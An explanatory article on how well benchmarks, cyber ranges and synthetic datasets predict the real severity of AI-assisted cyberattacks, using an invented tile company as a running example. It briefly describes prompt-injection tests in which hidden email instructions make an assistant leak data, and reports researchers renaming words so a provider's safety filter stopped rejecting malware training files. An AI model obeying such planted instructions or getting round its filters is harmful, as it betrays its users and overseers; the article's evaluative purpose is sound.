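# How realistic are tests of AI-assisted cyberattacks? Synthetic data, constrained experiments and the unknown severity of real attacks

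## What the tests measure and what severity means

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an intrusion, theft or act of sabotage against a computer system in which the attacker uses an AI model for part of the work. The model is nearly always a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can interpret and produce language and code. AI developers, universities and government institutes have been testing for several years how well these models can attack computers, mostly using puzzles, artificial data and simulated networks. Companies and security agencies want to know how much damage the models will do to real organisations, and researchers disagree about how well the tests can predict this. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that the tests are inadequate for this purpose.

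Brandt Tiles is an invented company that sells bathroom tiles to builders. It has 120 employees, a website where customers check stock, a file server, an order database and a contractor who looks after these systems two days a week. Suppose a research team builds a copy of this network and has an AI system attack it, and the AI takes control of every machine in three attempts out of ten. The owner of Brandt Tiles would want to know how worried to be.

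### From single questions to agents

At the low end of AI assistance, an attacker types questions into an ordinary chat window and does everything else by hand. Lukošiūtė and Swanda built an evaluation around this use. One of their questions is whether a user can directly read a certain part of a Linux machine's file system and search it for access keys. A system administrator might ask the same question in routine work.

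An agent, at the other end, is an LLM connected to tools that acts over many steps. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes the difference as a loop. A bare model returns one response to one prompt, while an agent repeatedly looks at the current state (the output of a network scan, for example), picks an action, carries it out and uses the result to decide what to do next. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Nie and colleagues complain that researchers use "agent" loosely, some for a single model with a tool attached and others for a team of models that plan and criticise each other's work.

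Much of real practice lies in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, described collaboration between humans and AI as the dominant pattern, in which people set the strategy, divide the operation into manageable pieces and step in when the model gets stuck. According to the report, no general-purpose AI system was known to have carried out a real attack from end to end. Attackers have since come to use agents somewhat more. By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reports from several sectors of incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security testers wrote for their own work and that attackers now use too, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

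### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker would need several steps to break into Brandt Tiles. The first is reconnaissance, which means gathering information about the target. A program crawls the company's website and finds a forgotten page that a developer once used for debugging. The attacker gains initial access on discovering that this page runs whatever a visitor types as a command on the web server. These commands have only the few rights of the website's own account, so the next step is privilege escalation, in which the attacker uses a second weakness to gain administrator rights. The next step, lateral movement, takes the attacker from the web server to the file server and the order database, which have no direct connection to the internet. There the attacker can carry out the objective, which might be to copy the customer list, or to encrypt the orders and demand a ransom.

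*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same path through an example network, including the hidden debugging page, but its attacker must also get past the security software on the first machine before moving on.

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, the usual catalogue of attacker behaviour. MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations". It separates tactics, the attacker's reasons for doing something, from techniques, the ways of doing it. The October 2026 version lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It includes all the stages above in some form, along with others such as stealing passwords and keeping access after breaking in.

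Two of the tactics are about avoiding detection. MITRE defines Stealth as hiding one's actions so that they look like normal behaviour, and Defense Impairment as breaking security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening. An attacker needs neither on a test network that nobody monitors. Tests can omit other tactics in the catalogue too. None of the 100 questions in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own evaluation concerns initial access or lateral movement.

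### Six kinds of evidence

Evidence about AI and cyberattacks comes in roughly six kinds, from wholly artificial to wholly real. Many of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Nearly all the tests are constrained settings, experiments that leave out parts of the real situation, such as defenders, users or security software.

Question sets and datasets are the tests least like a real attack. They test real knowledge, but there is no machine to break into, and the material may be synthetic data, made by researchers or models rather than collected from real systems, users or attacks. A model might explain lateral movement perfectly and still be unable to move from one Brandt Tiles server to the next. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says question sets are useful in early development and for tracking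 whether a new version has got worse, but warns that on their own they may not reflect the higher skills of an attacker.

In an isolated challenge, the model has to carry out a task. The best-known type is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security puzzle that the solver completes by finding a hidden string. The programs and commands are real, but the solver knows that someone has put the string within reach, an assurance that an attacker targeting Brandt Tiles would not have. Often the vulnerability has been planted too. Other isolated tasks use flaws from real software, though Liu and colleagues point out that tests of attacks on websites often start from a service already known to be vulnerable, so the model doesn't have to find one.

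A cyber range, such as the research team's copy of Brandt Tiles, is a simulated computer network where an attack of many steps can safely run from start to finish. The machines and software in a range work like real ones, but no real business uses them, and there is usually no active defender, meaning a person or team that watches the network and responds to an intrusion while it is under way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds some of the best-known ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes its ranges as easier than real targets because they had no defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

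Some of that criticism is now out of date. Several of the ranges that Liu and colleagues built include decoy machines and security software. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no planted route. Both models solved it in every completed run.

Authorised tests on live networks are more realistic. In a penetration test, an organisation permits someone to attack its systems and report what they find. The network, its users and its security software are all real, but the intruder has permission, agreed limits and no wish to do damage. Some slightly less realistic tests use a working copy of a real system. AISI had models look for configuration mistakes in a staging version of its own research platform, where engineers normally try out changes.

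Unlike the tests above, experiments on people measure what people do with the help of AI or when faced with it. Researchers may give volunteers an attack task, some with a model and some without, to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with AI than the same kind of person does without it. Or they may make the volunteers the targets and count how many click on a link in a fraudulent email. The volunteers' behaviour is real, but the stakes are artificial, and often the task is too. Some uplift trials have used capture-the-flag challenges, so this kind of evidence can be realistic about people but quite unrealistic about networks. The order of the six kinds of evidence is therefore rough.

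Records of actual attacks are the only evidence in which the attacker, the victim, the defences and the loss are all real. However, someone has to reconstruct afterwards, from traces, what the AI contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that incident reports rarely allow this to be done confidently, because a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, better detection or something unrelated. The records also leave out every attack that nobody noticed or reported.

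Researchers therefore lose experimental control as they move closer to real attacks. A team can run the copy of Brandt Tiles ten times with each of five models, then change one thing and run it all again. But nobody can rerun a real attack without the AI to see whether it would have worked anyway.

### Capability and severity

Capability is what a model can do when someone directs it at a task under given conditions. Operational severity is the harm an attack method causes in practice, which depends on how often attackers use it, how often it succeeds and how much its victims lose. A test score measures capability. It provides some evidence of how often an attack succeeds under the test's conditions, but almost none of how often attackers try it or how much victims lose.

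The research team's result is still useful because it shows that the weaknesses in Brandt Tiles' network form a complete route, and that an agent can follow it without human guidance. If the copy is accurate, the contractor should start fixing the weaknesses today. But the agent did not have to avoid detection, because nobody was monitoring the network. The team also did not learn whether a criminal would bother to attack a tile wholesaler's network when a forged invoice might bring in the same money with less effort. The size of the loss depends on things the copy did not include, such as whether last night's backup works.

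The same score of three successes in ten could lead to very different outcomes, as two scenarios with invented figures show. In the first, the agent is so noisy that ordinary security software stops it within minutes, and few people other than professional testers use it. The one time it gets through, Brandt Tiles restores its backup and loses a morning. In the second, a gang can afford to run the agent against 20,000 small firms in a weekend. If one firm in a hundred has the same weaknesses as Brandt Tiles, 200 firms are vulnerable, and if the agent does as well against them as it did against the copy, it gains control of 60. Most of those 60 kept their backups on the same network and lose their order books.

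LLMs could write fluent fraudulent emails by the end of 2022, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda did not find the expected large wave of phishing in the statistics. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, while another count fell suddenly after a provider of free web addresses shut down. They suspect that writing the emails had never been what held criminals back, though they acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. Slow adoption now looks like the better guess, because a year later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it very likely that AI had contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfake fraud.

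Finding a real flaw in a real system also does not show how severe real attacks are. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how British officials used AI models to search the government's own published code. The search produced 407 findings, some of them critical, but no evidence that anyone had exploited any of them. The officials were right to repair the critical flaws, which could have done harm later, but none of the flaws had caused any known harm by then.

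Attacks can also become more severe without new methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC announced a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked before. But they could now attack faster, more persistently, more cheaply and on a larger scale, helped by publicly available frameworks and cheap, capable models. More attacks with AI need not mean more attacks overall, because some of these attackers would presumably have done the work by hand otherwise.

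The realism gap is the difference between the severity a test result suggests and what happens in real attacks. A test may be easier than a real attack because there is certain to be a way in, nobody is on guard, or the model saw the answers during its training. A test may also draw out less than an attacker would, because testers can put only limited effort into elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, training and computing to get a model's best performance. In April, AISI gave each attempt on its ranges a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the best model was still improving when the budget ran out. Lukošiūtė and Swanda similarly note that the tester's scaffold is only one of many that an adversary might build. And if a model fails a test because of one simple mistake, a person working with it in a real attack may quickly correct that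 mistake.

The same result can overstate the danger in one way and understate it in another. The copy of Brandt Tiles's network had no security software, which made the agent look more dangerous than it would be on the real network. But the research team also stopped after ten attempts and used a scaffold it had built in a week, while an extortion gang could spend a month and make more attempts. The owner cannot tell from three successes in ten which error is larger.

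## What reviews of the research literature have found

A review of many studies can show how common a weakness in testing is, but rarely how much that weakness changed any one result. Several teams have counted such weaknesses in the research on language models and security. Their counts support the complaint that much of the evidence comes from artificial conditions, but only some of the studies they reviewed concern attacks on organisations.

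Such audits are older than LLMs. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. One of the ten was "lab-only evaluation", which means testing a system only in the laboratory without discussing its practical limits. More than half made this mistake at least in part.

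### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

Three of the same researchers later helped write a follow-up on language models, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025). The team searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024 whose main contribution depended on an LLM. Of over 1,000 candidates, 72 qualified. The team checked these for nine pitfalls that can undermine a study's results and found at least one in every paper.

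Fifteen researchers did the labelling. Two of them read and judged each paper independently, then met to settle their differences. They labelled each pitfall as present, partly present, likely present, absent, not applicable or too unclear to judge from the text. They chose "likely present" when they had good reason to suspect a pitfall but no proof, for example when a test dataset was already on the web before a developer collected a model's training data. A larger group settled the 25 hardest of the 648 judgements. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, averaging 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

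Six of the pitfalls matter most when interpreting a test score. The counts below include cases where a pitfall was only partly or likely present, and the last column shows which way each pitfall would usually skew a result.

| Pitfall | Meaning | Papers (of 72) | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the exact model version | 62 | None in itself, but others cannot repeat the test |
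| Data leakage | The model may have seen test material in training | 47 | Too high |
| Surrogate fallacy | The authors apply results from one model to others | 34 | Either way |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model, which receives only part of it | 24 | Too low |
| Prompt sensitivity | One fixed or vague prompt serves for every model | 23 | Often too low |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 22 | Too high |

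Some of the pitfalls make models look less capable than they are, so these counts do not show that tests exaggerate what models can do overall. Many older models could read only 512 tokens at once, which can cut off the code that contains the flaw. Evertz and colleagues calculated that about half of the vulnerable functions in three standard datasets are longer than that. Eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities used at least one model with a limit this short. Current models accept far longer inputs, so this problem mostly affects older results.

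The finding that every paper has a pitfall is also less serious than it sounds, because the most common pitfall by far is failing to name a model's exact version. That omission does not inflate a score, but it can matter a good deal to anyone who relies on the result. When the team reran a published method for detecting hate speech with three versions of GPT-4, the share of hateful posts it caught ranged from 41% to 82%.

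The 72 papers discussed only 15.7% of their own pitfalls, and none discussed model ambiguity, such as missing version numbers. Even excluding model ambiguity, they discussed only about a fifth of their pitfalls.

None of the six topics into which the team sorted the 72 papers is breaking into networks. Of the papers, 38 study the security or safety of language models themselves, such as ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The rest mostly use models to find, repair or avoid flaws in software, though finding flaws helps attackers too. The nine pitfalls also leave out lab-only evaluation, the simplification that matters most to the owner of Brandt Tiles, because the team wanted to add to the older list rather than repeat it. *Chasing Shadows* is good evidence of careless habits in the field, but it does not show how common lab-only evaluation is.

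### How much leakage can change a score

Evertz and colleagues also tested the effects of some of the pitfalls. To study data leakage, they trained CodeT5+, a fairly small model for code, to recognise vulnerable functions in three public datasets. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They then trained five more models per dataset, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the test set to the training data.

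They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, and recall, R, is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 ranges from 0 for a detector that finds nothing to 1 for a perfect detector. Leaking 20% of the test data raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the increase was nearly proportional to the size of the leak. This is roughly what would happen if the model memorised the leaked examples and did no better on the others. For example, if a detector with precision and recall of 0.5 began to get a fifth of the test completely right and performed the same on the rest, its F1 would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

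However, the experiment exposed the model heavily to the leaked examples, training it on them ten times with labels showing which functions were vulnerable. A large commercial model may have had only incidental exposure to the same code, without those labels.

The team therefore looked for signs of leakage in seven models, including versions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using PrimeVul, a dataset of real flaws from public software projects, they gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes on code changes, and asked it to complete them. No model reproduced any note or function, even when the team counted a completion as a match if it shared only 75% of its words with the original. The team also trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,000 complete notes, in case its safety training was suppressing memories, but this made no difference. They found no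 trace of the relevant projects in the web archives that OpenAI had listed as training material for GPT-3.

These probes do not rule out leakage, because a model can learn from code that it cannot reproduce verbatim. But they show why a pitfall does not prove that a result is wrong. The code in PrimeVul comes from well-known public projects, the kind of source that raises suspicion of leakage. Of the 47 papers in the leakage count, 27 have only the label "likely present".

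### What counts as real data

The review by Nie and colleagues is more relevant to attacks, because all 100 papers it covers concern agents that do security work. They classified the test data as fully synthetic in 9 papers, semi-synthetic in 47 and fully real in 36. Semi-synthetic data combine real components with artificial ones, such as generated tasks or a simulated network. The other eight papers gave too little information to classify their data.

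Many of these agents defend systems or repair code. The review lists 34 papers under penetration testing and red-teaming, in which the agent plays the attacker. These papers are less encouraging on realism. Comparing the review's lists shows that 20 used semi-synthetic data, ten used fully real data, one used fully synthetic data, and three are unclassified.

Even the ten studies mostly used systems that an outsider would not call real. Five of them tested agents on capture-the-flag challenges or on machines from HackTheBox and VulnHub, which supply deliberately vulnerable systems for practice. Another, CVE-Bench, reproduces real web applications with known critical flaws inside sandboxes. "Fully real" evidently means that the software or challenge existed before the study, even if no business depended on the system and no one was defending it. Nie and colleagues acknowledge the difference,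 noting that real networks have noisy monitoring data, old systems and incomplete lists of what is connected.

The papers also differ from real attacks in how much people are involved. Attackers have mostly used AI under human direction, but according to the review, 95 of the 100 systems can run fully autonomously, while only five require a person's input at certain decisions and three treat the person as a continuing partner. The literature therefore largely measures AI working without a person to correct it, which may make the threat look smaller. Only 12 papers compared their system with human performance, so most do not show whether an attacker would gain anything by using it.

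### What happens after the break-in

Far fewer papers study the later stages of an intrusion than the early ones. Nie and colleagues found 17 papers on reconnaissance and 14 on initial access, but only three on privilege escalation, two on lateral movement and two on exfiltration (copying data out of the network). They found none on persistence, the methods an intruder uses to keep access.

The review classifies 14 papers as full end-to-end penetration tests, but only two of them include lateral movement. In most of the others, the test ends once the agent has exploited a weakness on one machine. At Brandt Tiles, that machine would be the web server, which doesn't hold the customer list or the orders.

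Even the count of two papers for exfiltration is generous, because one of them, AgentDojo, tests whether hidden instructions in an email or a document can trick an AI assistant into working for someone else. The deceived assistant leaks the data, and no AI agent breaks into a network. Only *Building Adaptative and Transparent Cyber Agents with Local Language Models* (Rigaki, Catania and García, 2026) covers every stage from reconnaissance to exfiltration except persistence, and it uses a simulated network.

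The gap in the evidence as a whole is smaller than the gap in the papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed. They counted only peer-reviewed papers up to March 2026 and left out preprints and industry reports, so their review misses the cyber ranges from AISI and from Liu and colleagues, where agents have to move from machine to machine. But attackers do most of the damage after the break-in, and academic researchers have studied that stage least.

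### Home-made emails and shared test networks

*A systematic literature review of large language models in phishing attack generation* (Sivaneswaran, Hewage and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 36 studies it reviewed used datasets the researchers had assembled themselves rather than public benchmarks. The review selected these studies from 142 records in five academic databases, covering January 2023 to early 2025. Among the studies on detecting phishing websites, for example, six collected pages by hand, three used OpenPhish and three used PhishTank (both public feeds of reported phishing pages). Four other sources appeared once each.

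The review's "manual" category includes genuine pages that someone collected as well as emails that someone invented or had a model write, so a manual dataset is not necessarily artificial. The count therefore mainly shows that results are hard to compare, because if two teams test their detectors on different private collections, a difference in their scores may come from the emails rather than the detectors. How well the invented emails resemble what criminals send is a separate problem.

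Sivaneswaran and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LLMs have intensified the threat. The 36 studies they reviewed show that models are able to write persuasive messages and help to recognise them. The review's evidence about real attacks comes from national statistics, such as the 193,407 complaints of phishing and spoofing that the FBI's complaint centre received in 2024. These figures do not separate messages written with AI from the rest. The review also reports that phishing roughly doubled early in the pandemic in 2020, well before ChatGPT was available. Its conclusion may be right, but the studies it covers do not establish it.

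By contrast, teams that research detecting and stopping intrusions tend to share a few test beds. Seven of the papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed used simulations in the style of CAGE, a series of public contests in which a program defends a simulated network. Other studies take their alerts from old public datasets. *Cognitive SOC* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Lovén, 2025) used several agents to turn security alerts into written accounts of an incident, and reported that 99.6% of the claims in these accounts were linked to evidence. The 1,000 alerts came from UNSW-NB15, a 2015 dataset for which researchers generated attack traffic in a university laboratory.

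When studies share a simulated network, their results can be compared, unlike those of the phishing studies. But several seemingly independent successes may then depend on the peculiarities of that one network. If a simulated defender does well in seven papers that use the same kind of simulation, a company learns less than it would from tests on seven different networks.

### What counts as a successful attack

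*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) found that researchers do not agree on what success means. The review covered 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had released code, prompts or data, along with 11 benchmarks. Most of the studies concern attacks on AI agents, for instance through false entries in an agent's memory, so they provide little evidence of how well an agent can attack a company.

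The tests are narrow even within their own subject. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested agents working alone, and only seven tested a defence. Baek and colleagues warn against applying these counts to the whole field because they chose the 22 studies partly for their public materials. Ten of the 11 benchmarks are associated with studies among the 22, so the figures for benchmarks and studies largely describe the same evidence.

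Many of the studies report an "attack success rate", but success may mean that a model wrote forbidden text, chose a malicious tool, disclosed information or changed something in an outside system. Baek and colleagues propose separating three levels: changing the model's response, redirecting what the agent does, and causing a harmful change that someone can verify. A similar separation would help with attacks that AI carries out. A model may suggest the right command for entering the Brandt Tiles web server, and an agent may run it successfully, but the business is harmed only when it loses its orders.

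### How a laboratory result becomes a real one

Results can also seem more realistic as later papers repeat them. One example is the claim that AI agents can exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which ordinarily means flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Nie and colleagues define zero-day discovery as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities in realistic settings. Their review puts two systems in this category: AgentFuzz, a tool that found 34 new flaws in 20 popular open-source applications, and HPTSA, a team of agents that, in the review's words, "exploits 14 real-world zero-day vulnerabilities".

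*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), which describes HPTSA, uses "zero-day" to mean a flaw unknown to the agent. Other people had already found and published all 14 vulnerabilities in the test. The researchers chose ones that became public after the model's training data ended, set up the vulnerable software in a sandbox and did not tell the agents what was wrong with it. The review also repeats that HPTSA did 4.3 times better than earlier agent designs on these same 14 flaws.

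The experiment was reasonable. It showed that the agents could find and use a weakness without a hint, which is harder than exploiting one described in advance. But someone who read only the review's summary would probably imagine an attack that no company could have prevented by updating its software. If the contractor at Brandt Tiles installs security updates promptly, an agent that can exploit only published flaws will find few of them there. No update would be available at first for a flaw like those AgentFuzz discovered.

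## How synthetic, balanced and leaked data distort results

Tests of detectors support opposite claims about AI-written attacks. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reports that traditional email filters do much worse once an LLM has reworded a message. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that detectors can catch LLM-written phishing if software cleans up the text first. If filters fail, Brandt Tiles should expect more fraudulent emails to reach its staff, but if cleaning up the text is enough, AI adds little to the danger. Both conclusions depend on the emails used in the tests, and researchers often use models to write those emails.

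*Robust ML-based Detection* used ChatGPT and Llama to generate about 300 phishing emails. The models' safety training made many of them unconvincing, so only 88 remained after manual inspection. A criminal might use a model without such restrictions and keep only the messages that get replies. Those messages could be easier or harder to detect than the 88 in the study.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* used an LLM to turn 3,300 real emails into 19,800 variants, six for each original. This keeps more of the structure of real mail, but the set contains far fewer than 19,800 independent examples. If a tester puts some variants of an email in the training data and others in the test data, the detector is tested on near-copies of emails it was trained on. The dataset records which original each variant came from, so a careful tester can avoid this.

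### Emails that give themselves away

A model can also score well by picking up a pattern that exists only because of how the data was made. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) describes a clear case. Its main dataset has 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, all synthetic. Each phishing email contains a real malicious link from a public feed, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the text around it. By design, the legitimate emails never sound urgent, ask the reader to verify anything or request a password. In 98.4% of them, the link's domain (the company's internet name) matches the domain in the sender's address.

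Much ordinary office mail looks different from the dataset's legitimate emails. A builder might send Brandt Tiles a link to a drawing on Google Drive, or urgently ask someone to confirm a delivery. Nearly all the legitimate emails in the dataset also mention earlier contact, but the dataset contains no earlier correspondence for a detector to check.

Litvak wrote instructions that told models to compare the domain of the sender's address with the domain of the link. With these, GPT-4o-mini blocked 93.7% of the phishing emails and only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. Litvak then generated another 100 legitimate emails whose links led to a different domain, such as a shared document or a meeting tool. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, went from blocking 1.1% of legitimate emails to 89%. The rule also failed on 73 phishing emails in which the attacker had registered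 one domain for both the address and the link. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of those.

The extra 100 emails are an extreme sample, because every one breaks the pattern. The false-alarm rate on real mail would presumably fall between 3.8% and 72%, depending on how often a company's correspondents link to other sites. Litvak's realism check doesn't narrow that range. At least six of 11 models accepted 98.7% of the legitimate emails under at least one set of instructions, but this mainly shows that models rate model-written emails as plausible.

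### Why balanced samples flatter a detector

Half of Litvak's emails are phishing. Researchers often balance a dataset like this so that a detector sees plenty of both kinds, but attacks are much rarer in real traffic. The difference has a large effect on precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks:

Precision = (detection rate × prevalence) / (detection rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

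The detection rate is the share of attacks the detector flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and prevalence is the share of all items that are attacks.

If a filter detects 99% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a test with 1,000 of each produces 990 correct alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. If Brandt Tiles then receives 100,000 emails, of which 100 are malicious, the same filter catches 99 of the attacks but also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless emails. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real, a precision of about 9%.

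GPT-4o-mini's results in Litvak's main test give a precision of 96% on the balanced set. If only one email in a thousand were phishing, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 2.4%, even if real mail followed the pattern as neatly as the synthetic mail does.

The number of alarms affects severity because someone has to deal with them. The part-time contractor at Brandt Tiles will not investigate 1,098 warnings carefully, and will probably make the filter less sensitive, which lets more than one attack in a hundred through. A balanced test can therefore make a company look better protected than it is. If attackers used AI to send ten times as many malicious emails, the filter's precision would rise to about 50%, but ten times as many attacks would also get past it.

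Balanced data is easier to correct for than an artefact like the matching domains. A reader can put a realistic prevalence into the formula if a paper gives both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but not if it gives only accuracy or an F1 score.

### Malware records that a model wrote

Synthetic malware often cannot run. In *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection*, Rollinson and Polatidis (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini produce rows of data about imaginary malicious apps, such as how often an app calls each operating system function and which permissions it requests. These rows are not working programs, so a detector's score on them is poor evidence about whether antivirus software would stop malware written by an AI.

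Rollinson and Polatidis first trained the model further on 50 real records of a banking trojan and 50 of a ransomware family. OpenAI's safety filter rejected the training files until they replaced words such as "malware" with neutral ones. In early attempts, the model returned from 179 to more than 7,000 columns, and later it repeated the same record. The researchers fixed these faults and compared the results with real data by eye, without formal statistical tests.

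The researchers then trained five kinds of detector on the synthetic malware and real harmless apps, and tested them on real malware and real harmless apps. The detectors caught 0.8% to 18% of the real ransomware, while the same kinds of detector caught 97% to 99% after training on real examples. They caught 18% to 48% of the banking trojan samples. For a third family, the researchers had given the model more examples and trained it for longer, and most of the detectors caught 60% to 80% of the samples.

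The detectors most likely learned to tell synthetic rows from real ones. All the malware in their training data came from GPT-4.1-mini and all the harmless apps were real, so any pattern the model consistently produced would separate the two groups perfectly. Real ransomware doesn't have those patterns, which would explain why the detectors missed it.

Rollinson and Polatidis also found that adding synthetic records to real ones did little harm to detection. But they mixed the two before splitting them into training and test data, so nearly a quarter of the banking-trojan records in both were synthetic. The synthetic records may have been easy to recognise in this test too.

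### Faults in a standard traffic dataset

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used datasets for intrusion detection, by recording traffic that real software generated in a test network. The recording covers 40 hours over five days, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). Programs imitated office users while researchers ran common attack tools against the machines. Another program grouped the data packets into flows, each meant to represent one connection. Detectors learn from about 80 statistics that this program calculated for each flow, such as its duration.

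Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, checked each of these steps and found faults in most of them:

- The program treated a connection as over when one side had finished sending, although the other side still had to finish too. The leftover packets became separate flows with the label of the original. These meaningless fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset.
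- The labels depended only on the addresses involved and the time of day. Many flows have the label of a web attack even though the attacker sent no data in them.
- One tool was supposed to overload a web server by holding connections open, but it asked the server to close them, which made the attack ineffective.
- The files include addresses and timestamps. A detector could learn that everything from one machine on a certain afternoon is an attack.

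Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic. Detectors then scored higher than anyone had previously reported on the dataset, so the faults had not simply inflated results. Wrong labels can lower a detector's score by counting correct answers as errors, while a detector that relies on timestamps can score well without learning anything useful. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, later found many more errors in the dataset and its 2018 successor, and published corrected versions.

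Correcting the labels doesn't make the attacks more varied. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) used the corrected data and set four detectors to a false-alarm rate of 1%. All four caught at least 99.9% of familiar attacks. When Zaro changed the statistics of those attacks, within limits an attacker could plausibly manage, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7%. But when Zaro left a whole family of attacks out of the training data and tested the detectors on it, the best one caught 76.2% on average and the worst 22.8%. Zaro had planned to use the altered attacks as a stand-in for new ones, and had held out whole families only to check that this worked.

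A company that hears its detector stops 99% of "new" synthetic attacks should therefore ask how new those attacks are. The higher figures may be more relevant for now, because the attackers Britain's NCSC described in November were using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster. But those figures come from one test network, and traffic at Brandt Tiles would look different.

### How PrimeVul changed the scores for finding flaws

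Datasets of vulnerable code usually contain real code, but the labels may be wrong. BigVul, long a popular dataset, labels a function (a small unit of a program) as vulnerable if programmers changed it while fixing a security flaw. But a fix often changes harmless functions too, for example so that they pass along an extra piece of information. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) examined 100 of the functions that BigVul labels as vulnerable and judged that only 39 were.

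In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to build a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the only function that a security fix changed, or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. They removed duplicates, because in one older dataset 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data. They also split the code by date, so that detectors were trained on older flaws and tested on newer ones.

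StarCoder2, a model for code, had an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. The drop is real but slightly misleading, because the lower score comes from a version trained on BigVul's bad labels. After training on PrimeVul, the model still scored only 18.05% there. When Ding and colleagues tested it on pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, it classified both correctly in only 2.3% of pairs.

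Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 functions as vulnerable across three of the older datasets, and none could be identified as vulnerable from the function alone. For example, a function that divides by a number it receives is dangerous only if another part of the program can send it a zero. Detectors had still scored well on these datasets, and so did a simple program that used only how often each word occurred in the code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) reports a similar result on a newer benchmark, where the best language model had an F1 score of 20.69% and a simple classifier using basic measurements of the code had 20.32%.

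Newer models still do badly on PrimeVul's pairs. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2. The models got between 7% and 18% of the pairs right. On a larger collection of pairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score, 0.67, but a program that flags everything would score the same. GPT-5.2 called both versions vulnerable in 82% of those pairs.

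The models' internal activity may contain more information about vulnerabilities than their answers reflect. In experiments on smaller models, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on this activity, and it ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 78% of pairs of similar length. *Reva* (2026), which also probes a model's internal activity, reached about 66% accuracy on PrimeVul, where guessing would give 50%.

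PrimeVul discredited the earlier high scores, but its low scores don't show that AI is bad at finding flaws, because an attacker can read the whole program, run it and see whether it crashes. AgentFuzz, for example, found new flaws in complete applications.

### What a model has already seen

Flaws in public software are documented on the web through vulnerability database entries, repaired code, and often explanations and working exploits. AI developers collect much of their training data from the web, so a model may have been trained on the answer before it is tested. It can then appear to discover a flaw that it has partly memorised. Evertz and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by training a small model on labelled test examples.

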